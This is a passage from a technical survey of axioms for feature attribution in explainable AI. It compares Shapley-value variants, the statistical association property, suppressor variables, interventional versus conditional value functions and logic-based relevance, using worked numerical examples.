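The greater problem is that the framework allows attributions that explain nothing. For example, putting all the weight on $x$ itself gives every feature the score $f(x)$, which is linear and continuous but uninformative. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing the measures by how well they perform on models with known answers, and do this for recall, the share of important features that get a large score. But recall does not penalize large scores for unimportant features. For the model $3x_1$, putting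 the weight for both features at the point $(1,1)$ gives each feature a score of 3. Recall is then perfect, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

### What the total is for

The best argument against all these proposals is that completeness gives the size of a score a fixed meaning. If a model estimates a risk of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the baseline, a score of 0.1 means the feature accounts for a third of the difference. Sarpong and Commey define attribution as the decomposition of a prediction into contributions, and by that definition a method without completeness is not an attribution method.

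For a product of ten features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 1 and each feature has a Banzhaf value of $1/512$. A reader who sees ten scores of about 0.002 beside an output of 1 will think that something else produced the output. For a majority vote among three features, each Banzhaf score is $1/2$, so the scores add up to $3/2$, more than the output's rise of 1.

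Rescaling the scores to the right total doesn't solve this. The scaling factor depends on the model, so linearity fails. In the alarm example, the Banzhaf scores sum to $1/4$ but the output changes by 0, so rescaling sets every score to zero. Kwon and Zou cite a theorem that two semivalues with the same total for every game are identical, so changing the weights must also change the total for some game.

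Semivalue scores do have a meaning, so the reply goes too far if it implies otherwise. A Banzhaf value of $1/4$ means that adding the feature to a randomly chosen group raises the output by $1/4$ on average. The score is in the units of the output, but it isn't a share of any total.

Whether to give up completeness depends on how people will use the scores. A data scientist who wants to keep the best ten of 200 features can use any semivalue that ranks them well. A bank that tells a customer how much of a higher risk estimate comes from their debts needs the scores to add up, because it is dividing the increase into shares. Completeness also provides a check on the computation. Adding up the scores would usually reveal the rounding errors that Li and colleagues measured in the Shapley algorithm, but Banzhaf values have no known total to compare the sum with.

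## Statistical association: should attributions depend on the data as well as the model?

Every axiom so far concerns only the function that a model computes, not the training data or the target (the real-world quantity that the model is supposed to predict). But people often read attributions as information about the world. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for blood pressure will probably conclude that blood pressure is related to the disease.

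In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend an axiom meant to make this kind of conclusion safe. The statistical association property (SAP) allows a method to mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. A feature with such an association may still get a score of zero.

### A feature that only removes noise

Suppose one microphone records a signal $z$, which is either 1 or $-1$, plus engine noise $e$. A second microphone next to the engine records only the noise. The features are $x_1=z+e$ and $x_2=e$, the target is $z$, and the best model is $x_1-x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. The noise is independent of the signal, so $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $z$, but the model needs it to remove the noise from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

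If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is $(4,3)$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG and the baseline Shapley value both give the scores $(4,-3)$. If the noise is 100, they give $(101,-100)$. The second feature's score grows in magnitude with the noise, although that feature carries no information about the target.

SAP requires that score to be zero, so no method can satisfy both SAP and sensitivity(a). The input $(4,3)$ and the baseline $(4,5)$ can both occur in the data, with signals of 1 and $-1$ respectively. They differ only in $x_2$ and the outputs differ, so sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero score for $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues regard sensitivity as a meaningful sanity check, but one that can't show whether an explanation is correct or useful for a purpose.

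They think suppressors are common in practice. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the reading, and a method that violates SAP will highlight age.

### Which methods pass

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores of a dozen or so methods for a more general version of this example, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Whenever there is any correlation, the best classifier gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. Plain gradients, IG, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations all then give it importance. So do Shapley values, whether they average over absent features with or without regard to the features that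 are present. (The printed formula for IG contains squares that don't belong there, but the correct score, the weight times the change in the feature, is also nonzero in general.)

All the methods that pass use correlations in the data. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the microphone example the output is $z$, which has a covariance of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. The M-plot shows the model's average output among data points that share a value of one feature. For the second microphone, that average is zero whatever the value of $x_2$. FIRM, which measures how much this average varies, also passes.

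One version of the Shapley value also passes. It uses the weights of a single model to divide up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains. The same method fails if one refits the model for every subset of features, because adding the second microphone improves the fit.

Wilming and colleagues proved these results for a linear model with two features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to other models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear approximation around one input, as LIME does, and then converts the approximation's weights in a way similar to Pattern's. In the paper's benchmark, PatternLocal gave less credit to suppressors than competing methods did.

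### What it means to use a feature

Haufe and colleagues argue for SAP by pointing to what people use attributions for, such as checking a model, making scientific discoveries and finding something to intervene on. Suppose that a hiring model gives some weight to an applicant's sex. The model may treat sex as evidence about job performance, or it may subtract a sex-related distortion from another feature, such as a biased test score, which helps make the output independent of sex. An auditor who sees only a large attribution score can't distinguish the two cases. The microphone example also makes it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature, because a louder engine raises both readings by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged.

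The opposing argument is that an explanation of the model should include the second microphone because the model uses it. If the cable comes loose and the second reading drops from 3 to 0, the output jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer who trusted a score of zero might remove the microphone and ruin the system. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. The score of $-3$ therefore describes the function correctly, but it doesn't imply that the feature is informative about the target.

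SAP is also too strict as an axiom about the data. Suppose the features are two fair coin tosses, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone is independent of the target, so SAP requires both scores to be zero, although the two coins together determine the target. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,0)$, a perfect model's output rises from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. SAP therefore contradicts completeness even without the other axioms.

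*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper in favour of SAP, acknowledges that suppressors depend on the target once the other features are known, but argues that features with only this kind of dependence can be of little practical interest and need a different interpretation. This argument is plausible for engine noise but not for the coins.

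A real cause can lack an association with its effect. Let recovery be $y=2h+d$, where $h$ is a patient's health and $d$ is the dose of a drug. Suppose that $h$ and $d$ are jointly normal with variance 1, and that their correlation is $-0.5$ because doctors give sicker patients higher doses. The covariance of dose and recovery is $2(-0.5)+1=0$, so they are independent. Under SAP, the drug can then get no credit, even though it works. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but with limited data a near-cancellation is enough to make the association statistically insignificant. The example contradicts Haufe and colleagues' claim that SAP is necessary for finding intervention targets.

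### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, agree that one has to look at features together. The coins show this, but their own example, the product of two 0/1 features, does not, because each factor is associated with the product. They keep the Shapley formula but change how it treats the other features, which they call the context.

Their main example is a glucose test that a patient takes after breakfast. The reading is

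$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The prior probability of diabetes is 15%, and $C$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but not once we know the reading. With $G=140$, the probability of diabetes is about 93% after an average breakfast and 2% after a breakfast with $C=100$, because the large breakfast already explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective.

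The cc-Shapley value treats the context features as if someone had set them by hand. If someone sets the glucose level to 140, we can't infer anything about diabetes or breakfast from it, so carbohydrates get a score of exactly zero. In the coin example, setting one coin is equivalent to observing it, so both coins keep their credit. The method therefore handles both cases, which SAP could not.

cc-Shapley values don't satisfy completeness. For the patient with $G=140$ and $C=100$, the probability of diabetes falls from 15% to 2%. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are about $0.17$ for glucose and $-0.30$ for breakfast, which sum to the change of $-0.13$. The cc-Shapley values are $0.17$ and $0$, which sum to $0.17$. Someone who read only these two scores would think that the test had raised the patient's risk. The method also requires a causal graph, which generally can't be inferred from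 data alone, and it explains the best estimate of the target rather than the output of a particular model.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

The same dispute arises over the choice of value function. The conditional value function averages the model's output over only the data points that match the present features. The interventional, or marginal, value function fills in the absent features from the data regardless of the values of the present ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree when the features are independent.

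*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the conditional and interventional value functions on a model that ignores one of its two features. Let $f=x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of it. At the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1 and the average output is $1/2$. With the conditional value function, knowing either feature determines the output, so each gets $1/4$. The conditional Shapley value therefore violates the dummy axiom for $f$. With the interventional value function, $x_1$ gets $1/2$ and $x_2$ gets 0.

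The model uses the suppressor, which has no association with the target, but ignores the copy even though it is as informative as the original.

| Method | Suppressor: $f=x_1-x_2$ at $(4,3)$ | Copy: $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 4, $-3$ | 1/2, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.88, 0.12 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Pattern | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

An attribution method can use the data and still violate SAP. The conditional scores, which assume normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, give the suppressor, the second microphone, a little credit. A reading of 4 on the first microphone already suggests a signal of 1, and the second microphone gets credit for removing the remaining doubt.

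Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by distinguishing the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into an algorithm. We can change one of these numbers without changing the others, however the features affect each other in the world. The resulting average output is exactly the interventional value function. The SHAP paper proposed the conditional version and used the interventional one only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

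Janzing and colleagues also reply to an objection from Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Suppose $x_1=2$ in 90% of the data and $x_2=2$ in half of it. At $(2,2)$, $x_1$ scores $0.1$ and $x_2$ scores $0.5$, although the features are interchangeable in $f$ and have equal values. Janzing and colleagues find this sensible because $x_2=2$ is rarer than $x_1=2$, so it accounts for more of the difference between the output and its average. When the reference is a distribution, the symmetry axiom should apply only to features that are also interchangeable in the data.

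### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. Their two cases are a loan decision and a search for genes.

For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, then moved each applicant's features to their means one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed, because in a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when feature $i$ moves to its mean. The experiment is therefore better read as showing what the score means. An applicant who wants to change the bank's output needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses.

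In the gene experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional one, because it can give credit to genes that the model dropped. The dummy axiom rules out such credit, which is unhelpful when the aim is to find causal genes rather than explain a particular model. Interventional scores also recovered more of the causal genes when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a related model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A biologist can therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

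A score for an unused feature can also be informative. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from a health survey without using body mass index, and the conditional Shapley value still assigned the index some credit because it was correlated with the other features. An auditor could similarly look for hidden reliance on a protected attribute, although a plain correlation analysis might work just as well.

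### Inputs that never occur

Interventional methods have to run the model on artificial inputs. In census data, they may combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. Such inputs lie off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data occur, and the model's output there may be arbitrary.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how interventional Shapley values can hide bias. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional Shapley value of sex was zero for the retrained network, but the conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero correctly shows that the retrained network does not use sex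 as an input, but it does not help a regulator determine whether the decisions still favour men.

The conditional Shapley value satisfies a stronger form of implementation invariance, in which two models get the same scores if they agree on all inputs that occur, even if they differ on other inputs. This property is incompatible with dummy and completeness together. In the copy example, $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ agree on all the data, so they must get the same scores. Dummy requires a score of zero for $x_2$ in $f$ and for $x_1$ in $g$. Both features must therefore score zero in both models, but completeness requires the scores to sum to $1/2$.

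Artificial inputs can mislead even people who care only about the model. Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 features that normally move together, plus 1% outliers in which the first five features moved the opposite way. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Interventional explanations mix features from different points, which breaks the correlations between them, so the calculation itself produced outliers.

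For a perfect model, the conditional value function becomes $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the features that are present. The scores then measure how much each feature helps predict the label. To test this, Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The conditional scores of one random forest closely matched the scores they got by training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features.

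The conditional averages are hard to estimate. With ten yes/no features, one can average over the matching data points, but with many features hardly any match. Frye and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate the averages. Its errors affect the explanation, so a strange score may come from either model.

### Causes before effects

The conditional Shapley value divides credit equally between a feature and its copy. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object that one of the two may cause the other and deserve all the credit. They drop the symmetry axiom and allow any weighting of the orders in which features are added. To explain an output by its root causes, they use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. Using the reverse orders instead favours immediate causes. The analyst doesn't need a full causal graph, since features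 with no known causal order can be added in any order.

They state that these weighted averages are the only methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy. This claim needs one more condition, for the same reason as the claim that only path methods satisfy the IG axioms. With two features, a method could give one order a weight of 2 and the other a weight of $-1$. It would still satisfy all three axioms, but its scores in the copy example would be $(1,-1/2)$. An axiom that rules out negative scores for features that never lower any group's value would exclude this method.

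In the census data, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the highest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Much of the information about income in marital status, occupation and working hours is predictable from sex, and the new order credits that information to sex.

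*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps symmetry and changes the value function instead. The new function is defined by interventions on features in the world, so setting a cause also changes its effects. A feature's score can then be split into a direct part and an indirect part through other features. The intervention in Janzing and colleagues' argument, by contrast, changes only the numbers that enter the model.

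Suppose that $x_1$ records whether a switch is on, $x_2$ records whether the lamp it controls is lit, and the model reads only the lamp, so $f=x_2$. The switch is on half of the time. At the input $(1,1)$, the four versions divide the difference of $1/2$ as follows:

| Shapley value | Question | Switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | How would the output change if we edited the model's inputs? | 0 | 1/2 |
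| Conditional | How much does each feature help us to predict the output? | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | How much does it help if we learn causes before their effects? | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal | How would the output change if we changed the feature in the world? | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last two rows depend on knowledge that isn't in the data. If a timer controlled both the switch and the lamp, the data would look the same, but flipping the switch by hand would not light the lamp, so the causal scores would be $(0,1/2)$. According to the documentation of *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes all these variants, users should supply at least a partial causal order for the asymmetric and causal versions. For the causal version, they must also specify which groups of features share a hidden common cause.

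### Separating interaction from dependence

SAP gives zero to the second microphone and to each coin, though for different reasons. The microphone helps because its noise is correlated with the noise in the other one, and the coins help because they interact. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, report these contributions separately. They start from a feature's total importance, measured as how much less of the target's variance the best predictor can explain without that feature. They then split it into three parts:

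- the standalone part, which is how much the feature explains by itself;
- the interaction part, which is the variance that no sum of one function of the feature and another of the remaining features can explain;
- the dependence part, which comes from correlations between the feature and the rest, and can be positive or negative.

Both the second microphone and a coin have a standalone part of zero. The microphone's whole contribution is dependence and the coin's is interaction.

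In one of their examples, homework adds 4 points to an exam score and a review session adds 2. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but three quarters do exactly one of the two. Students who attend the session and students who don't both average 3 points, because most of those who attend have skipped their homework. The session therefore has a standalone part of 0, and Pattern would also give it a score of 0. But homework alone explains only 2.25 of the total variance of 3, and adding the session explains the remaining 0.75. The session's total importance is therefore 0.75, all of it from dependence.

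This decomposition can distinguish cases that every Shapley value based on predictive power treats as identical. Compare $y=x_1+x_2$, with independent standard normal features, to $y=x_1+x_2+\sqrt6\,x_1x_2$, with a correlation of $1/2$ between the features. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so Shapley values computed from these shares are the same. König and colleagues find no interaction or dependence in the first case. In the second, they find that interaction contributes 26% of the variance and dependence cancels this with an equal negative contribution.

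On a dataset of about 6,500 wines, residual sugar had one of the highest total scores for predicting quality but little value on its own. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so the effects cancel unless you know both. Like Pattern, the decomposition describes a whole dataset, so it can't explain why a particular wine got a low prediction. It also describes the best possible predictor, and a trained model may use the same features differently.

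## Logical relevance: zero scores for features that no minimal explanation needs

SAP gives a zero score to features that are not associated with the target. Another proposal, from researchers who explain models by logical proof, gives a zero score to features that play no part in guaranteeing the model's prediction. Applying it requires only the function and the values that each feature can take.

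A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the prediction at $x$ if every possible input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same prediction:

$$y_S=x_S\ \Longrightarrow\ f(y)=f(x)\qquad\text{for every input } y.$$

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any of its features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, state this as an axiom.

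One can also define a feature as relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values one could change to get a different prediction.

### A loan with two yes/no features

Suppose a bank refuses a loan only if the applicant has no collateral and has defaulted before. Let $x_1=1$ mean collateral and $x_2=1$ a past default, so that $f(1,0)=f(1,1)=f(0,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=0$. We want to explain why the bank approves an applicant with both collateral and a past default, $(1,1)$.

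Collateral alone guarantees approval, but the past default alone does not, because $f(0,1)=0$. The only sufficient reason is therefore $x_1=1$, and the default is irrelevant. Relevance depends on the input. For an applicant at $(0,0)$, the clean record is the only sufficient reason, so collateral is irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, assume that all four inputs are equally likely, and let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values. The features are independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions agree:

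| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 |
| $x_2=1$ | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

Collateral adds $1/4$ if it comes first and $1/2$ if it comes second, so it scores $3/8$. The default adds $-1/4$ if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores $-1/8$. The axiom requires the default's score to be zero.

### Stronger examples

An irrelevant feature can have a larger score, in absolute value, than every relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva give a function of four binary features that is 0 only at 0000, 0011 and 0101. At the input 0001 the output is 1, and the only sufficient reason consists of the last three features. Each of them scores about 0.12, while the irrelevant first feature scores about $-0.17$.

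A relevant feature can also score zero. Let $x_1$ be a switch that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1=0$. At $(1,1,1)$ the sufficient reasons are $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. But $x_1$ contributes $1/4$ when added to $\{x_2\}$ and $-1/4$ when added to $\{x_3\}$. These contributions cancel, and its Shapley value is 0.

With numerical outputs, both failures can occur at once. Létoffé and colleagues use a small regression tree that returns 1 when $x_1=1$, and otherwise returns $-1/2$ if $x_2=0$ and $3/2$ if $x_2=1$. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, yet it scores 0 and $x_2$ scores $1/4$. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the two outputs for $x_1=0$ with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. Then $x_1$ still scores 0 and $x_2$ scores $\alpha$, so the irrelevant feature can be given any score by changing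 outputs that the applicant's value of $x_1$ rules out. In a three-feature tree from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), the one relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant ones score $1/12$ and $-1/2$.

Changing the reference doesn't help. For a function that returns 1 if $x_1=1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise, the baseline Shapley values at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ are $(0,1)$. IG gives the same scores if we write the function as $x_1+2(1-x_1)x_2$.

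### How often it happens

Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values for all 65,536 yes/no functions of four features at all 16 inputs. They report the share of functions that fail at one input or more:

| Failure | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
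| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one scores zero | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate how common the problem is for a single explanation. Wrong rankings occurred in about 10% of the combinations of function and input (105,184 of 1,048,576). Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to compute.

The decision trees trained on six public datasets are closer to practice. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at between 3% and 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and at more than half of inputs for three datasets. No relevant feature in these trees had a score of exactly zero. The scores were exact, so approximation error can't explain the wrong rankings. Approximation error is a further problem in practice, since the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores at only 3.5% of inputs.

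### What the axiom rules out

The relevance axiom implies the familiar dummy and sensitivity(a) axioms. Dummy holds because a feature that $f$ does not depend on never belongs to a sufficient reason. Sensitivity(a) holds because a feature is relevant if changing it alone changes the output.

But the axiom contradicts completeness. In the loan example with a baseline of $(0,0)$, the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the scores must sum to zero. The default must score zero, so collateral must too, even though it is relevant. Measuring from the average output causes the same contradiction in other models. For example, if applicants without collateral got outputs of 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 0, the average output would be 1, the same as the applicant's.

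It contradicts linearity as well. The loan function is the sum of two simpler functions:

$$f=x_1+(1-x_1)(1-x_2).$$

At $(1,1)$, the default is irrelevant in both $f$ and the first term, so by linearity it must score zero in the second term. But the second term is 0 whenever either feature is 1, so each feature alone guarantees that term's value at $(1,1)$. Both features are therefore relevant in the second term, and neither may score zero there.

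### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function for the failures and keep Shapley's formula. Their new value function is

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the loan example, only the sets that contain collateral have value 1, so the scores are $(1,0)$. For the switch at $(1,1,1)$, the scores are $(1/6,2/3,1/6)$.

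These scores provably obey the axiom. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient, so a feature can add only 0 or 1 to a group. If feature $i$ adds 1 to the group $S$, then $S$ and $i$ together contain a sufficient reason. That reason must include $i$, since otherwise $S$ would already be sufficient. Conversely, if $i$ belongs to a sufficient reason, it adds 1 to the rest of that reason. Every group has a positive weight in Shapley's formula, so the score is positive exactly when the feature is relevant.

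This construction is known in political science as the Shapley-Shubik index of voting power, where a party's score is its chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one. The scores are never negative and always sum to 1, so a reader can't tell from them that the past default counted against the applicant, or how far the output moved. Létoffé and colleagues consider it an advantage that the scores don't depend on numerical outputs, because labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no meaningful average.

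When the output is a number, someone must decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues set this tolerance at 0.5 in the regression tree example, but then $x_2=1$ is also sufficient, because it keeps the output at either 1 or $3/2$. Both features are therefore relevant, and the repaired scores are $(1/2,1/2)$. The example works only with a smaller tolerance, and the 2026 overview uses exact equality.

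They also tried a milder repair, which replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 if it doesn't, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one at 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. But the repair changes nothing in the loan example, where the output is already 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

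### Scores built directly from sufficient reasons

One can also score features from a list of all the sufficient reasons, and *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to do so. The Holler-Packel index counts the reasons that contain a feature. The Deegan-Packel index weights each of those reasons by $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of features in the reason, and adds up the weights. The responsibility index is $1/k$ for the smallest reason that contains the feature, with $k$ defined the same way.

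In their example, a lender approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a high credit score, and anyone with a large bank balance. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three sufficient reasons: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. The table compares the three indices with the repaired Shapley value for this applicant and for the switch at $(1,1,1)$.

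| Score | Age, purpose | Credit, balance | Switch: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 each | 1 each | 1, 2, 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 each | 1 each | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Repaired Shapley | 1/12 each | 5/12 each | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

All three indices satisfy symmetry and give zero to features that appear in no reason. Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel also satisfy minimal monotonicity, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the feature keeps all its reasons and gains new ones. Each of these two is the only index that satisfies all three axioms and whose scores add up to a particular total. For Deegan-Packel the total is the number of reasons, and for Holler-Packel it is the sum of the reasons' sizes. Either total is hard to justify without already having chosen the index.

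The responsibility index needs different axioms. If one feature's smallest reason is smaller than another's, the first feature must score at least as high as the second. A feature whose only reason is itself must score 1. If several features are merged into one, the merged feature's score must not exceed the sum of their scores, and must equal that sum if the features together form the smallest reason for each of them.

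Biradar and colleagues prove that no such score can satisfy symmetry and minimal monotonicity, give unused features zero, and always total 1. Three functions at $(1,1,1)$ show this. For "$x_1$ and $x_2$", the first two features must score $1/2$ each. For "$x_3$", the third must score 1. For "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$", each feature appears in the same minimal explanations as before, so the scores must be $(1/2,1/2,1)$, which sum to 2. The repaired Shapley value keeps the total at 1 but violates minimal monotonicity, and its scores for the last function are $(1/6,1/6,2/3)$.

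They tested the indices on classifiers built to deceive explanation software. Such a classifier predicts from race when an input looks realistic and from harmless features when it looks artificial. Many of the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate look artificial. On data about 6,172 criminal defendants, SHAP ranked race first for 42% of people, the first two indices for 87%, and the responsibility index for 95%. But the responsibility index allows ties, and it also ranked each of the two harmless features first, alone or tied, for about 61% of people.

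### What the score of $-1/8$ means

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* argues that if Shapley values capture the importance of features, they should be closely connected to the features that logical explanations select. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) says Shapley values are untrustworthy if their ranking of features is provably inadequate.

A defender of Shapley values can reject that connection. The loan decision depends on the past default, because $f(0,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=0$. The dummy axiom therefore doesn't require a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves show that an irrelevant feature is one that never affects whether a set is sufficient, so it is a dummy in $v_a$ but not necessarily in $f$.

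The score of $-1/8$ is the average of two effects. Learning of a past default lowers the chance of approval from $3/4$ to $1/2$ for someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, and leaves it unchanged for someone who already knows about the collateral. The score's negative sign correctly shows that the default counted against the applicant.

The same reasoning explains the four-feature example. The output can be 0 only if the first feature is 0, so learning that this feature is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. A large negative score for the first feature is therefore reasonable, even though the other three features guarantee the output without it.

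An earlier critique, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The loan score has one, but only if the reader knows that the score is an average. An applicant would be wrong to think $-1/8$ means that the default nearly led to this loan being refused, since with collateral they would have been approved either way. Shapley values are harder to defend for the regression tree, because two opposite effects of $x_1$ cancel to give a score of 0, and a bar chart of the scores would suggest that $x_1$ did nothing.

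### The cost of a guarantee

Proving that a set of features is sufficient means proving that no change to the remaining features alters the prediction, or equivalently, that no adversarial example exists while the chosen features stay fixed. For neural networks, researchers translate the network into an optimization problem and pass it to a solver. Marques-Silva and colleagues write that such reasoning remains a challenge for highly complex models.

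Starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn finds one sufficient reason with one check per feature. Repaired Shapley values take many more checks. In any order of arrival, exactly one feature completes the guarantee, and a binary search finds it in about 10 checks for an image of 784 pixels. A sample of 1,000 orders would therefore take about 10,000 checks, each a proof about the network, to explain a single prediction.

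The difficulty extends beyond neural networks. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard even for a restricted class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. Anyone who could compute the scores quickly could also decide quickly which features are relevant by checking which scores are zero, and deciding relevance is already known to be hard for these circuits.

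Marques-Silva and colleagues' nuSHAP software avoids the proofs by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that agrees with $x$ on those features has the same prediction as $x$. On images of handwritten digits, this took 49 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. The two methods' top five features hardly overlapped on the digits, with a mean similarity of 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but agreed fairly well on a dataset with only four features, where the mean was 0.84.

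They conclude that SHAP misleads in almost all of their tests and that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to. But they use nuSHAP as the standard of correctness, and its guarantee covers only the sampled inputs. If the sample for the loan example missed $(0,1)$, every sampled applicant would be approved. The empty set would then count as sufficient, and both features would score zero. For images with 784 pixels, a sample of about 2,900 misses nearly all possible inputs.

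### All possible inputs

Even with unlimited computing power, a guarantee over all inputs may be too strict. Suppose a model has 21 yes/no features and returns $x_1$, except that it returns 0 when exactly one of the other 20 features is 0. When all features are 1, the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ alone preserves that output for all but 20 of the 1,048,576 combinations of the other features. But if any of those other features is left free, setting it alone to 0 changes the output. The only sufficient reason is therefore the full set of features, and the repaired Shapley value gives each feature $1/21$.

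With uniform inputs, the ordinary Shapley value gives $x_1$ about 0.45 and each of the others about 0.002. These scores describe the model's usual behavior much better than the repaired scores, which better describe what an attacker could do, since changing any one feature flips the output. Image classifiers that fail under tiny perturbations have the same problem on a larger scale.

Probabilistic abductive explanations relax the standard by requiring the prediction to hold for only, say, 99% of the matching inputs. In the example, $x_1$ alone is then sufficient. But if we also fix 18 of the other features at 1, two remain free, and two of the four combinations of their values change the output. Adding features can therefore make a sufficient set insufficient, which the proof for the repaired scores assumed could not happen.

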